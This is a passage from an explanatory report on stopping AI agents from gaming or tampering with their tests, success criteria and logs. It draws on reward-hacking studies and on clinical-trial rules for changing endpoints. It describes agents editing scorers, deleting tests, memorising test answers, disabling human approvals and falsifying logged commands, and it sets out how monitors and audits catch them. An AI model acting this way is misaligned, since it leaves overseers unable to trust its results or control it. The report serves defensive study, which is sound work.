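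The language models' failure on this point is more informative. The judge and the critics had figures showing that the groups came from different sites, but they still accepted most of the claims with this flaw instead of applying the rule.

The experiment doesn't measure the effect of freezing the plan, because no version let the agent rewrite its plan after seeing the results. Every method judged the same frozen claims, so the experiment compares only ways of deciding whether those claims held up. The case for freezing still rests on the arithmetic of multiple outcomes and on experience in medicine. A frozen plan is also weaker evidence here than in a new trial, because the scans already existed and a language model may have learned from published papers which effects they show.

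When Wei and colleagues let the system work alone, it wrote and ran 289 plans, and the Full standard rejected 215 of them (74%). They then reran the plans on fresh data where they could. Of the 65 rerun findings that had originally passed, 16 passed all five checks again, compared with 5 of the 144 that had originally failed. Many of the failures on fresh data were due to small samples, and 41 of the 65 did replicate. The frozen criteria evidently separated stronger findings from weaker ones, but passing them did not guarantee that a finding would pass again on new data.

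After a plan fails, the agent may propose a revised analysis, but the original keeps its failing verdict and each further attempt faces a stricter threshold. The revision may not change the predictor, the expected direction, the datasets or the thresholds, or drop a variable that the original adjusted for.

In one case, the agent tested whether the brain's fluid-filled ventricles are larger in older people. The confound check failed because the scans had been processed with four different versions of the same software, and the version was related to age. The agent proposed three revisions that adjusted for the version. The system rejected one without running it because it also restricted the sample to people aged 65 or over, a subgroup not on the permitted list. The other two passed and held up on fresh data.

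### Who may write the criteria?

CONFIRM's agents write much of their own success criteria. This is often sensible, because a user may ask for a web application in one sentence without knowing how to test it. But an agent that writes the criteria can write easy ones. CONFIRM limits this with rules that apply to any plan. Nobody has such rules for every kind of software, so another party has to approve the agent's draft criteria before the work begins.

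Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) first described the feature lists discussed earlier, which an agent may draft but not revise. Anthropic introduced them because agents working on a large application over many sessions tended to declare the job finished when they saw that some features existed. For a copy of Anthropic's chat website, the first session listed more than 200 features, each with steps for checking it and a "passes" field initially set to false. According to the training company JR Academy, later sessions may only change that field from false to true, and may not remove or otherwise edit any entry.

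The division is sound, but the method relies on instructions to enforce it. Anthropic's prompting guide suggests telling the model that it is "unacceptable to remove or edit tests". The Dreadnode experiments showed that instructions like this reduce cheating but don't end it. The harness could enforce the rule by comparing the list before and after each session and rejecting every change except to the "passes" field. Even then, the agent that built a feature also decides whether it passes, so the field is no more reliable than any other self-report until a separate test sets it.

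A fixed list also preserves its author's mistakes. Prabaker and Wilson say that the first session could list hundreds of features and force later sessions to carry out mistaken design decisions. Signed lists have the same weakness, and the remedy is again to have somebody check the draft before it becomes binding.

In March 2026, Anthropic described a harness that includes such a check. Before writing any code for a new feature, the building agent proposes what it will build and how to verify it. A separate evaluator agent reviews the proposal, and the two revise it until they agree. The agreement for one part of a video-game editor contained 27 criteria. The evaluator then clicks through the finished program as a user would and checks each criterion. The work fails if it falls below the threshold on any of them.

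Anthropic separated the roles because agents praised their own work even when it was plainly mediocre. Even after the separation, the evaluator in early runs found real faults, then decided they were minor and approved the work. Anthropic had to rewrite its instructions several times before it was strict enough. In one demonstration, a single agent and the full harness were given the same one-sentence request. The single agent built a game editor whose games did not respond to the controls, while the full harness built one that worked, at more than 20 times the cost. One demonstration can't show how much of the improvement came from agreeing the criteria in advance.

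An approving agent must therefore be tested too, for instance on drafts with known gaps. It also should not be rewarded when the builder succeeds, or both would benefit from easy criteria. Somebody also has to store the agreed version where the builder cannot write to it. In Anthropic's harness, the two agents negotiate through shared files, and an agreement left in such a file is as easy to edit as the original `brief.md`.

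For the spam filter, the agent could usefully draft the criteria. It might notice that the brief doesn't mention mail in other languages and propose a separate target for it. The company would accept or reject the proposal before the agent had any scores. After 50 runs, the agent would know which targets its filter already met, so the same proposal would deserve much less trust.

### Which parts of a brief to lock

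The test we used for files also applies to each line of a brief. If changing a line could make the same work count as a success, the agent should be able to read it but not change it.

| Part of the brief | Example | What the agent could do by changing it | Agent's access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Make fewer mistakes on the company's incoming mail | Declare difficult mail out of scope | Read |
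| Requirements | Never block mail from existing customers | Drop the rule and block more mail | Read |
| Limits | Use no outside services | Send the mail to a stronger commercial filter | Read |
| Measure | Accuracy on all test messages | Report only the share of spam caught | Read |
| Threshold | At least 92% | Lower it to 90% | Read |
| Decision rule | One test of the final version | Report the best of 100 versions | Read |
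| Work plan | Try correcting misspelt words first | Nothing that affects the verdict | Read and write |
| Order of work | Spelling, then sender addresses | Nothing that affects the verdict | Read and write |
| Notes | "Removing all links made accuracy worse" | Nothing that affects the verdict | Read and write |

The agent must be able to read the locked lines, unlike the test labels, because it cannot meet a target it cannot see. The company should judge the work by its own copy of those lines, as it does with the scorer. The agent should also reread that copy at the start of each session, because a lock prevents tampering with the customer rule but doesn't stop the agent from losing track of it.

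Locking the work plan would do harm. Anthropic told its planning agent to avoid detailed technical instructions, because an early mistake in them would spread to everything built on them. It specified what the agents had to deliver and let them work out how. Agents also need to be free to update their notes. Anthropic's advice on long scientific projects recommends that agents record failed approaches so that later sessions do not repeat them. It also suggests letting agents add tests as they work, which is safe as long as an outside reference decides whether the work is right.

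A research plan can contain both a way of working and a rule for judging the result, and the two need to be separated. Ding and colleagues let their agents choose which ideas to pursue, but each plan had to state a hypothesis, the observations it predicted and the conditions for rejecting it. The software froze those statements. An agent could keep improving its code between trials, but it had to open a new plan to test a different hypothesis. The agent that analysed each trial did not see the hypothesis, which kept it from reading the expected answer into the data.

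## How is tampering detected?

Locks protect only the parts somebody thought to lock, and some locks fail. A company that wants to rely on an agent's result also needs evidence of what the agent did. It can compare file hashes, log which files the agent opened, recompute the score, run tests the agent has never seen, or have a second model read the changes.

### Comparing hashes

A changed hash shows that a file has changed, but not whether the change matters. The hash of `score.py` changes whether an edit fixes a typo in a comment or makes the script skip the unreadable messages, so somebody still has to read the edit.

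Comparing hashes only at the start and end of a job misses a file that the agent alters and then restores. The agent could remove the 22 unreadable messages from `test.csv`, run the scorer and put the messages back. The hashes would match, but `results.log` would show 92.02%. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) examined hundreds of recorded benchmark runs and found that agents usually did honest work first and started cheating partway through, with the median first attempt about 60% of the way into the run. A test harness can catch more of these temporary edits by comparing the hashes every time it computes a score.

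### Logging what the agent opens

A hash check can't detect that an agent copied labels out of `test.csv`, because copying them doesn't change the file. A file access log would show that the agent's program opened the file during training, which it had no reason to do. But the log would not show labels that the agent obtained elsewhere, such as from a published copy of the dataset.

The log also has to be safe from the agent. One method is to include in each entry the hash of the entry before it. If the agent deleted run 12 from the log, run 13 would still contain run 12's hash, which would reveal the deletion. An agent that could rewrite the whole log could recompute all the later hashes, so someone has to keep a recent hash where the agent cannot reach it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) does this by regularly publishing a hash on a public blockchain.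 In tests on simulated logs, the system detected every edited, deleted or reordered entry and raised no false alarms. It does not guarantee that every event reached the log, or that new entries are true once an attacker controls the computer that writes them.

The agent's own transcript is weaker evidence than a log kept by the surrounding software, because the transcript may not show which files the scorer read or where the final score came from. Zheng and colleagues tested their method, which uses such logs, on a set of staged honest and cheating runs. They compared it with a language model that saw only the task, the transcript and the result. Their method declined to judge about one run in eight and was right on 96% of the rest. The language model was right 36% of the time.

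### Recomputing the score

If `results.log` shows 92.02% and the company's own copies of `score.py` and `test.csv` give 90.0%, the company should use 90.0%. The figures may differ because the agent tampered with the scorer, or because it logged the score of an earlier version of the filter. Using a different version of a software library or retraining a model that starts from random values can also change the score slightly. If the company corrected the label on the invoice in its own copy of `test.csv` during the job, an untampered log would show 90.0% and the company's copies would give 90.1%.

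Such mismatches occur even when an agent has changed nothing. When Atinafu and Cohen ran a control agent that made no edits, the reported and trusted scores differed in 7 of 120 runs with one model and 4 of 120 with the other. They therefore classified a mismatch as inconclusive unless a changed hash or a forbidden read accompanied it.

Matching scores don't prove that the agent was honest either. If the agent writes the correct labels for 20 test messages into `filter.py`, its own scorer and the company's will both report 92.0%.

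### Held-out tests, edit detection and model judges compared

Held-out tests are designed to catch memorised answers like these. On new messages, the accuracy of the filter with 20 memorised labels should fall back to about 90%. The comparison needs many messages because scores also vary by chance. If a filter with no memorised labels has a true accuracy of 90%, its score on a second set of 1,000 messages will be at least two points lower than on the first about one time in 15.

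*EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared held-out tests, edit detection and model judges, and used human review to settle the flagged cases. The researchers gave three coding agents 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench. Each problem came in a folder with the task, a solution template, a file of test cases and the script that ran them. The agent could read and change everything in the folder. Without telling the agents, the researchers held back 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten. Nine problems were ambiguous because their tests rejected some correct answers or contradicted the task.

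The agents were Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Edit detection flagged any change to the test files, including deletion. The judge read the task and the finished program and classified the program as an honest attempt, a hack or a "heuristic", meaning a shortcut that passes many tests without solving the problem. One heuristic tried every possibility for small inputs and answered 0 for large ones.

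**Held-out tests.** Fourteen programs passed all the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test. Human review classed seven as hacks, three as heuristics and four as honest programs that were too slow or overlooked an unusual case. Each honest program had failed just one held-out test. The held-out tests missed three of Claude Code's heuristics, all for the same problem, because the test cases for that problem were poorly chosen.

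**Edit detection** flagged six runs, all by Gemini. In five, the agent deleted the test script after its program had passed. In the sixth, it removed the script's time limit while trying to fix what it thought was a fault. The researchers counted this as a hack, but the program also passed under the original script. Edit detection missed every program with memorised answers, because memorising them did not require changing the test files.

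**Model judges.** On the unambiguous problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known hacks, and two older models made no errors. On the nine ambiguous problems, GPT-5 raised two false alarms and missed two hacks. In both missed hacks, the agent had written its program to match a faulty test. The judge did not see the tests, so the program looked like an honest mistake.

Gabor and colleagues conclude that model judges were highly effective and that held-out tests added little. This conclusion applies to gaming more than to tampering, because they measured the judges only on programs by Codex and Claude Code, neither of which had changed a test file. If an agent wrote an ordinary faulty program and changed the test to accept it, a judge that saw only the program would probably classify it as an honest attempt, but edit detection would catch the change to the test.

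The comparison is also based on only about a dozen real hacks. The reviewers only spot-checked the programs that no method had flagged, so they could have overlooked some hacks. The programs were also short, which makes judging easier. In *ImpossibleBench*, model judges did much worse on large software projects than on LiveCodeBench problems.

### Why deleting or correcting a test can be innocent

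Gabor and colleagues think that Gemini deleted the test scripts because it had learned in training to clean up temporary files. In one run, it planned the deletion from the start but deleted the script only after its program had passed. The deletion did not improve the result, but it was still undesirable because someone might need the script again.

Correcting a test can make the result more accurate. One of the ambiguous problems asked for a pair of numbers meeting a certain condition. For one input, any positive whole number paired with 1 was correct, but the test accepted only 20250126 paired with 1. An agent that changed the test to accept the other correct answers would have repaired it. The benchmark still counts such edits as hacks, though Gabor and colleagues acknowledge that developers may want an agent to correct a faulty test.

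Tests also have to change when the software is meant to do something new. If the company decides that its filter may answer "unsure" as well as "spam" and "genuine", a test that allows only two answers is out of date. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) describes changing and deleting tests as a normal part of maintaining code. Agents often change tests. They changed at least one test file in 37% of the 1,259 performance fixes examined in *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), and most of the test files they touched already existed. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Moran, 2026) analysed 4,882 sets of changes that agents had proposed to software projects. Of the sets that changed code subject to testing, 49.6% also changed tests.

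An alarm on every test edit would therefore go off constantly in ordinary software work. Alarms are more useful on files that have no reason to change during a job, such as `score.py`. For other tests, the company can run the original versions on the finished work. If the work passes, as Gemini's programs did, the edits did not affect the verdict. If it fails, somebody has to decide whether the work or the original test is wrong.

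### Judging longer records

A judge that reads the whole record of a job can notice edits that don't show in the finished program, but it also has more to misread. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested judges on 517 records of coding work, each averaging 26 turns of conversation. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the records, 268 of which contained a hack, and three software engineers checked them. GPT-5.2, the best model when judges saw one record at a time, scored 45% on a measure that penalises both missed hacks and false alarms. It scored 63% when it saw ten records together. Comparison may help because a special case in the code can look reasonable until the judge sees other programs that don't need it.

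The judges often excused a hack because the user in the record had accepted the work, or because the agent had been open about what it was doing. If the spam-filter agent announced that it was skipping damaged messages and a busy manager replied "great", a judge might let the edit pass. Claude Opus 4.5, the most cautious judge, never flagged an honest record but missed many hacks. These models date from 2025, and a language model invented the examples, so current judges may do better or worse on real work.

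Judges can also use evidence from the other methods. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and gave two judges a log of the files each agent had read and written, its calls to the scorer, its final program and report, and the recomputed scores. With this information, a judge can check an agent's explanation against what the agent did.

### Auditing agents that rewrite themselves

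A self-improving agent makes a long series of changes to its own harness, most of them harmless. Wang and colleagues built a method for finding the harmful ones and applied it to the published records of five systems. They describe each suspect edit by the harness function it affects and the obligation it breaks. The functions are the five mentioned earlier, which they call execution, evaluation, selection, recording and propagation (what one version passes on to later ones).

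The seven obligations are conditions that an honest harness should meet. The conditions in the table come from the paper, and the breaches are examples of how they apply to the spam filter.

| Obligation | Condition | Possible breach |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement validity | A measurement supports the conclusion drawn from it | Testing only easy messages and calling the result accuracy on all mail |
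| Representational fidelity | A record matches what happened | Logging 92% for a run that scored 90% |
| Procedural integrity | A calculation or decision follows its set procedure | Adopting a new version without the required test |
| Authorisation and access | Actions stay within permitted limits | Reading `test.csv` during training |
| Protected files and states | A protected item keeps its contents | Changing labels in `test.csv` |
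| Provenance | An item is linked to its true source and version | Giving version 15 the score of version 12 |
| Completeness | Everything required is present when a decision is made | Leaving failed runs out of a comparison |

The edit that overwrites a computed accuracy with 1.0 just before saving it, for example, is a failure of recording and of representational fidelity.

Real harness changes are not labelled to show which edits are tampered, so Wang and colleagues planted tampered edits of their own. They took recorded changes from three self-improving systems and had OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol insert one to five pairs of edits into each. Both edits in a pair went in the same place and appeared to serve the same purpose, but only one broke an obligation. Because Sol wrote both, an auditor could not succeed just by recognising its coding style.

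The researchers then tested how well different models could find the planted tampering within a whole change.

| Auditor | Planted tampering found | Planted benign edits flagged | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 86.7% | 9.3% | $244 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.2% | 9.4% | $169 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained for this task | 83.4% | 81.2% | $4 |
| GPT 5.6 Terra | 79.0% | 6.2% | $93 |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 74.9% | 6.3% | $8 |
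| Grok 4.6 | 59.8% | 3.2% | $120 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 58.7% | 7.4% | $69 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 24.8% | 0.2% | $15 |

The share of tampering found means little by itself, because an auditor can find most tampering by flagging nearly everything, as the small Qwen model did. The auditors were also better at finding bad edits than at explaining them. Sol named the right function for 49% of the tampered edits and the right obligation for 61%, while the figures for Opus 5 were 53% and 55%.

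### What the audit found

Wang and colleagues chose Luna for the real records because of its low cost. ADAS and AFlow search for better designs for agents and their workflows. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) keeps a growing collection of coding agents that rewrite their own code, and HyperAgents also lets agents rewrite the procedure that improves them. ScientistOne is an automated research system whose agents change their workspace but not their harness.

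Luna flagged at least one edit in 18.3% to 84.6% of the iterations, or rounds of change. The last column below gives the number of harmless edits per iteration that would produce the same share of flagged iterations through false alarms alone, assuming Luna's 6.3% false-alarm rate applies independently to each edit.

| System | Iterations flagged | Findings per iteration | Harmless edits needed for the same share |
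|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | 29 |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 20 |
| DGM | 63.1% | 1.18 | 15 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 5 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 3 |

The systems also differed in where the suspect edits fell. In HyperAgents, 59% of the findings concerned evaluation. Recording was a weak point in DGM, with 30% of the findings, while in ADAS 42% concerned execution. An audit of the scoring code alone would have missed many of these findings.

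### How many of the findings are real?

Most of a detector's alarms can be false when tampering is rare, even if its false-alarm rate is low. Suppose 50 of 1,000 edits (5%) involve tampering. Luna would find about 37 of them. It would also wrongly flag about 60 of the 950 harmless edits, so fewer than four in ten of its flags would be correct. If half of the edits involved tampering, as in the planted pairs, more than nine in ten of its flags would be correct.

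False alarms also accumulate within an iteration. With ten harmless edits, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − 0.063)^10

or about 48%, if the errors are independent. An iteration therefore needs no tampering at all to have an almost even chance of being flagged.

By this estimate, false alarms alone could explain AFlow's 18.3%, since three harmless edits per iteration would be enough. They are a less convincing explanation for ADAS, where reaching 84.6% would take about 29 harmless edits per iteration. If errors on that many edits were independent, each flagged iteration would have about 2.1 findings, but Luna reported 1.3. Luna's errors may not be independent, though. A model that tends to report one questionable edit whenever it is asked to look for tampering could also flag a high share of iterations with few findings in each.

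The 6.3% may be too high for ordinary edits. Wang and colleagues measured it on benign edits written as counterparts to tampering, and those edits are probably harder to recognize as benign than a typical bug fix. The researchers also inspected a sample of Luna's findings by hand.

Their definition of tampering is also broader than the one used here, because it covers any broken obligation, whether or not the edit made the agent look better. Half of the findings in HyperAgents and 41% in ADAS concerned procedural integrity, which can include a skipped step that never affected a score. The 84.6% is therefore the share of iterations in which one model flagged a possible breach, and the share with inflated results could be much lower.

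An auditor's false-alarm rate depends partly on the chosen cut-off. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) had judges rate runs from 0 to 10 and set a separate cut-off for each judge and type of task, so that each cut-off would flag 5% of honest runs. A higher cut-off would reduce false alarms but miss more hacks. For an audit of thousands of edits, it may be cheaper to have a model like Luna screen them first and a stronger model or a person examine only what it flags.

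The same caution applies to the suspect edits that persisted, some of them from the first ten rounds to the last. The final best agents carried an average of 5.2 findings in HyperAgents and 3.5 in DGM, compared with 1.0 in ScientistOne and 0.3 in AFlow. But HyperAgents and DGM also ran for far longer, so findings had more time to accumulate. Later versions also inherit harmless early edits, so persistence doesn't show that selection favoured the suspect ones. Still, somebody who finds a bad edit in round 90 may have to check every version since round 5.

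### What a finished report cannot show

All these auditors compared a change with the earlier code. A reviewer who receives only the finished work has a harder task, because something may be missing that the reviewer doesn't know to expect. *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify* (Waks and Glocker, 2026) illustrates this with an argument and a small test.

The argument compares two approved plans, one that requires a certain measurement and one that makes it optional. Under both plans, the agent delivers the same package of results without the measurement. The package is acceptable only if the measurement was optional, but no reviewer, however capable, can tell from the package alone which plan applies.

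The test used eight pairs of study packages, with one sound package and one deliberately faulty package in each pair. Eighteen models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic judged each package separately, without seeing the approved plan. Six of the faults left a contradiction in the package. For instance, one study claimed that its results held in other settings but had only internal evidence, and another gave the methods it compared unequal resources. Between 16 and 18 of the models noticed each of these six faults.

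The other two faults were omissions. Only two judges flagged a package that did not state how the data was split for training and testing, and only one flagged a package without a required file of measurements. A simple program given the approved plan caught all eight faults and raised no false alarms.

The difference between contradictions and absences is striking, but the test cannot establish its cause. Waks and Glocker wrote all eight cases, only two of which were absences, and using 18 judges does not add more cases. The comparison with the program was deliberately unequal, because the program had the approved plan and a rule written for the particular fault. Nobody tested whether the judges would do as well with the same information.

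The instructions probably mattered too. They listed an undeclared data split and a missing measurement file among the faults to look for, but told the judges that missing evidence did not prove a fault and that they should abstain if they could not decide. No judge declared any faulty package sound. Across the faulty packages, the judges raised an objection in 104 of 144 cases, abstained in 32 and failed to give a usable answer in eight. Abstaining may have been the right response when the package did not show what the plan required.

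Waks and Glocker compare the problem to outcome switching in science. A trial article can be internally consistent and still leave out the trial's planned primary outcome. The COMPare team caught such omissions by checking each article against an earlier protocol or registry entry. Similarly, a reviewer who reads that the filter catches 95% of spam needs the original `brief.md` to notice that the company asked for a different measure.

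If an agent plans 24 experiments and reports only the 20 that succeeded, the report may look complete. Waks and Glocker propose fixing the list of expected runs before work begins and requiring the final record to account for every run, including failures. A retry would count as another attempt at the same run, so the agent could not replace a failure with a later success.

### Small changes that add up

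A reviewer who has the right plan and reads every change can still miss tampering that is spread over several steps. Gertler and colleagues describe an agent that edits a test to accept incomplete output, then gives a new tool permission to write files, and finally switches off the human approval that the tool required. Each change might have a reasonable explanation, but together they leave the agent with weaker checks and more power. Gertler and colleagues call this "progressive envelope degradation", where the envelope is the set of limits that the harness places on the model.

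The same thing can happen within one file. Suppose the spam-filter agent makes three changes to `score.py` over several days, without changing the filter:

| Change | Messages removed | Errors among them | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 900 of 1,000 (90.0%) |
| Skip empty messages | 5 | 4 | 899 of 995 (90.4%) |
| Skip near-duplicates | 10 | 7 | 896 of 985 (91.0%) |
| Skip messages in other languages | 15 | 12 | 893 of 970 (92.1%) |

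Each exclusion sounds reasonable, and none raises the score by much more than one point. A reviewer who compares each version only with the one before might approve all three. Comparing the last version with the first shows that the exclusions removed 30 messages, 23 of which the filter had misclassified. That is an error rate of 77%, against 10% overall.

The reviewer therefore needs the starting version and the whole sequence of changes. Gertler and colleagues propose keeping a record of each change that could affect how an agent works or how its work is checked. It would list the old and new settings, who requested and authorised the change, how long it applied and whether anyone reversed it. The record should be kept outside the agent's reach and allow only new entries.

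Even if the record is protected, an agent that decides what goes into it could switch off an approval and leave that change out. Gertler and colleagues therefore recommend recording changes where they take effect, and regularly comparing the record with settings that another system has observed directly. If the record shows that the approval is on but the observed setting is off, a change has gone unrecorded.

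Agents have already falsified records of this kind. In the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, agents shared ways to make the logged command differ from the one that ran. According to Gertler and colleagues, METR's investigators found small falsifications of this sort in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. Agents also tried to alter earlier entries, but the investigators did not establish that any had succeeded. Storage that only accepts new entries would have kept those entries intact, but it would also have preserved the false commands.

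## When may a locked test or target be changed, and by whom?

Locks and audits make it hard for an agent to change a test unnoticed, but locking a test also preserves its mistakes. Somebody must be able to correct a wrong label, such as the spam label on the invoice, and readers of the results must be able to tell the correction from tampering.

### How often tests are wrong

Careful checking in advance doesn't remove every fault. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI published in 2024, after three engineers independently reviewed each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks.

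In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required the solution to be written in one particular way. One set of tests called a function named `get_annotation`, a name the task did not mention, so a correct program that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that were not part of the task. One task described a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests also covered two other bugs.

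The 59.4% fault rate applies only to the tasks OpenAI reviewed, not to the whole benchmark. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that OpenAI selected those tasks based on model failures, which faulty tests can cause. The 82 faulty tasks mean that at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are faulty, and the share could be higher because the review left out the other 362.

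OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Reviewers working with AI agents judged 200 tasks broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 to be.

Tests can also be too lenient. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stricter tests for SWE-bench Verified and applied them to solutions that had already passed. The new tests rejected 19.8% of those solutions. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, moving it from first place to fifth. Some of the stricter tests were faulty at first. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, the researchers found new tests in 53 of the 500 tasks that depended on details of the reference solution, and had to revise or remove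 them.

An agent faced with a wrong test can fail honestly, cheat, or ask for help. In *ImpossibleBench*, giving models a way to ask for help sharply reduced cheating by some of them. But asking is useful only if somebody can answer, and that person needs rules for deciding when to change the test.

### Was the decision independent of the results?

A clinical trial that lasts for years can face the same problem. Another trial may answer its original question, or researchers may find a better way to measure the disease. Evans (2007), in *When and How Can Endpoints Be Changed after Initiation*, argues that researchers may then change even the primary outcome, provided that the decision does not depend on the trial's own results. "Endpoint" is another word for outcome. To judge independence, Evans asks three questions:

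- **Where did the new information come from?** Findings from another trial can justify a change, but a promising trend in the trial itself cannot.
- **Has anyone reviewed the trial's results so far?** If nobody has, nobody can have picked the new outcome because it was doing well.
- **Who is making the decision?** The people deciding should know nothing about the results.

Evans considers the last question the most important, and it rules out many obvious candidates. The trial's doctors may have noticed that some of their patients are improving, even if no statistician has analysed the data. The independent data monitoring committee may have seen the results for each treatment. Even a total for all patients can reveal something about each group's results. If 90% of the patients in a trial with two equal groups recover, at least 80% of those on the new drug must have recovered. Evans therefore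 suggests that the trial's leaders appoint an outside committee that has seen no data from the trial.

One of Evans's examples is a trial of two cholesterol-lowering treatments in patients who had undergone heart bypass surgery. Doctors took images of each patient's arteries at the start and again five years later. The researchers deliberately began without a primary outcome and chose one during the five years, before any second images existed. Evans does not recommend starting without a primary outcome, but the late choice could not have favoured either treatment.

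The rule can also exclude real findings. The Physicians' Health Study tested whether aspirin reduced deaths from any cause. Its monitoring committee recommended stopping the trial because aspirin looked unlikely to reduce deaths, although by then there was evidence that it prevented heart attacks. The US Food and Drug Administration declined to approve aspirin for preventing heart attacks because this had not been the trial's primary outcome. The finding may well have been real, but the trial measured several outcomes, and nobody could rule out that this one stood out by chance.

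### The remdesivir trial

ACTT-1, a US government trial, tested the antiviral drug remdesivir against a placebo in patients hospitalized with COVID-19. When it began in February 2020, the primary outcome was each patient's condition on day 15, measured on an eight-point scale that ran from full recovery to death. Reports from outside the trial then suggested that the illness often lasted longer than doctors had expected, so a comparison on one fixed day might miss a real benefit.

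On 22 March, when the trial had enrolled 72 of its eventual 1,062 patients, its statisticians proposed a different primary outcome, the time patients took to recover. They had seen no outcome data and did not know who had received remdesivir. The protocol changed on 2 April, and the old primary outcome became the main secondary one.

The published article described the change and gave the results for both the original and the new outcome. Half of the patients on remdesivir had recovered by day 10, compared with day 15 for those on the placebo. The original outcome also favoured remdesivir, so the conclusion did not depend on the change.

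The decision passes all three of Evans's tests. The reason came from outside the trial, and the statisticians knew nothing about the results. But they were not outsiders, so their independence depended on this blinding.

The change also raised a technical problem. If a trial includes planned early looks at the data, looks at the old outcome can affect the error rate for the new one when the two are correlated. *Group‐Sequential Designs With an Externally‐Driven Change of Primary Endpoint* offers a statistical correction for this. The correction assumes that no data from the trial influenced the decision to change the outcome, so it does not work if researchers chose the new outcome because its results looked good.

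### Less clear cases

CAPRICORN, a trial of the heart drug carvedilol, began with death from any cause as its primary outcome. Partway through, the monitoring committee noticed that fewer patients were dying than expected, so the trial would probably be too small to detect a difference. *The use of interim data and Data Monitoring Committee recommendations* recounts that the steering committee added a second primary outcome, which combined deaths with hospital admissions for heart disease. To keep the overall risk of a false success at 5% or less, the committee allowed 4.5% for the new outcome and 0.5% for the original one.

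Nobody can tell from the total number of deaths which treatment is ahead, and the committee that made the decision had not examined the data. But people with access to results first proposed the change, so readers have to trust that no other information passed between the two committees. The trial did disclose the change, and *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* quotes its account as an example of how to report one.

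A change made in a leukaemia trial in the same review of interim data is harder to defend. The researchers replaced the rate of complete remission with the time patients survived without the disease getting worse. They said they did this because one treatment group had a low response rate, which they could know only from comparing the groups' results.

### Approval, reporting and emergencies

Under section 312.30 of the US federal drug regulations, the sponsor of a later-stage trial must submit to the FDA any protocol change that significantly affects patients' safety, the trial's scope or its scientific quality. The sponsor may normally make the change only after submitting it and getting an ethics committee's approval.

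In an emergency, a sponsor may act at once to remove an apparent immediate hazard to patients, and notify the FDA and the ethics committee afterwards. This exception does not cover saving a trial that seems likely to fail.

An agent's test could have a similar exception. If a mistake in `score.py` caused the test to send replies to real customers, any engineer should be able to stop it immediately. Stopping the script does not improve the filter's score, so reviewing the decision afterward carries little risk. A change to a label or target can wait for approval.

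Evans recommends that researchers record a changed outcome in the protocol, the public registry and the statistical analysis plan. Their article should explain what prompted the change, who decided on it, whether they had seen unblinded data, and how the change might have biased the result. If the decision depended on the data, the article should warn that other trials need to confirm the finding.

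Readers may dispute even a properly timed change if they cannot see its history. In a trial of the diabetes drug pioglitazone, researchers added a combined outcome of death, heart attack and stroke to their analysis plan before unblinding. Critics later questioned the result because an earlier article listing the trial's outcomes had not included this one.

Targets can change for good reasons too. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* describes an eczema trial designed to detect a difference of 3 points on a symptom score. When evidence from outside the trial suggested that smaller differences also mattered, the researchers lowered the figure to 2.5 and raised the number of patients from 200 to 303, because smaller differences take more patients to detect. An agent that lowers its accuracy target from 92% to 90% because its filter has reached 90% has no outside evidence for the change.

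### Agreeing in advance what may change

Researchers can avoid some disputes by deciding beforehand which changes to allow. For example, the rules of the ISCHEMIA trial of heart disease treatments let an independent panel extend the trial or change its primary outcome if too few patients across the whole trial had a heart attack or died of heart disease. In January 2018, 11 months before the seven-year trial was due to end, its registry entry changed. The primary outcome now also included cardiac arrests that patients survived and hospital admissions for heart failure or unstable angina.

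*Downstream Change of the Primary Endpoint in the ISCHEMIA Trial* criticises the change, partly because extending the trial would have kept the original question. Late disclosure made matters worse. The full 2012 protocol, which contained the rule, appeared on the public registry only in February 2018, a month after the new outcome, so outsiders could not have known in advance that the rule existed.

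Waks and Glocker propose a similar arrangement for agents that do research, called a study contract. A person approves a fixed version of the study, which they write as

*C* = (*Q*, *D*, *A*, *M*, *R*, *O*, *H*, *Π*)

Here *Q* is the question and the scope of the claims, *D* the data, *A* the methods under comparison, *M* the measures and decision rules, *R* the list of expected runs, *O* the evidence that the study must produce, and *H* the record of who approved it. The last part, *Π*, is the adaptation policy. It sets which decisions the agent may make as results come in, when it may stop, and which changes need new approval.

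The policy lets an agent respond to what it finds without having to fix every step in advance. For the spam filter, it might allow any change to `filter.py`, up to 100 test runs, and a retry whenever a run crashes. It would not cover adding a second set of test messages. The agent could ask a person to approve that as an amendment, or it could use the second set in an exploratory study, which would support only a weaker claim. It could then report that the filter seemed to do well on the second set, but not that it had met the 92% target there.

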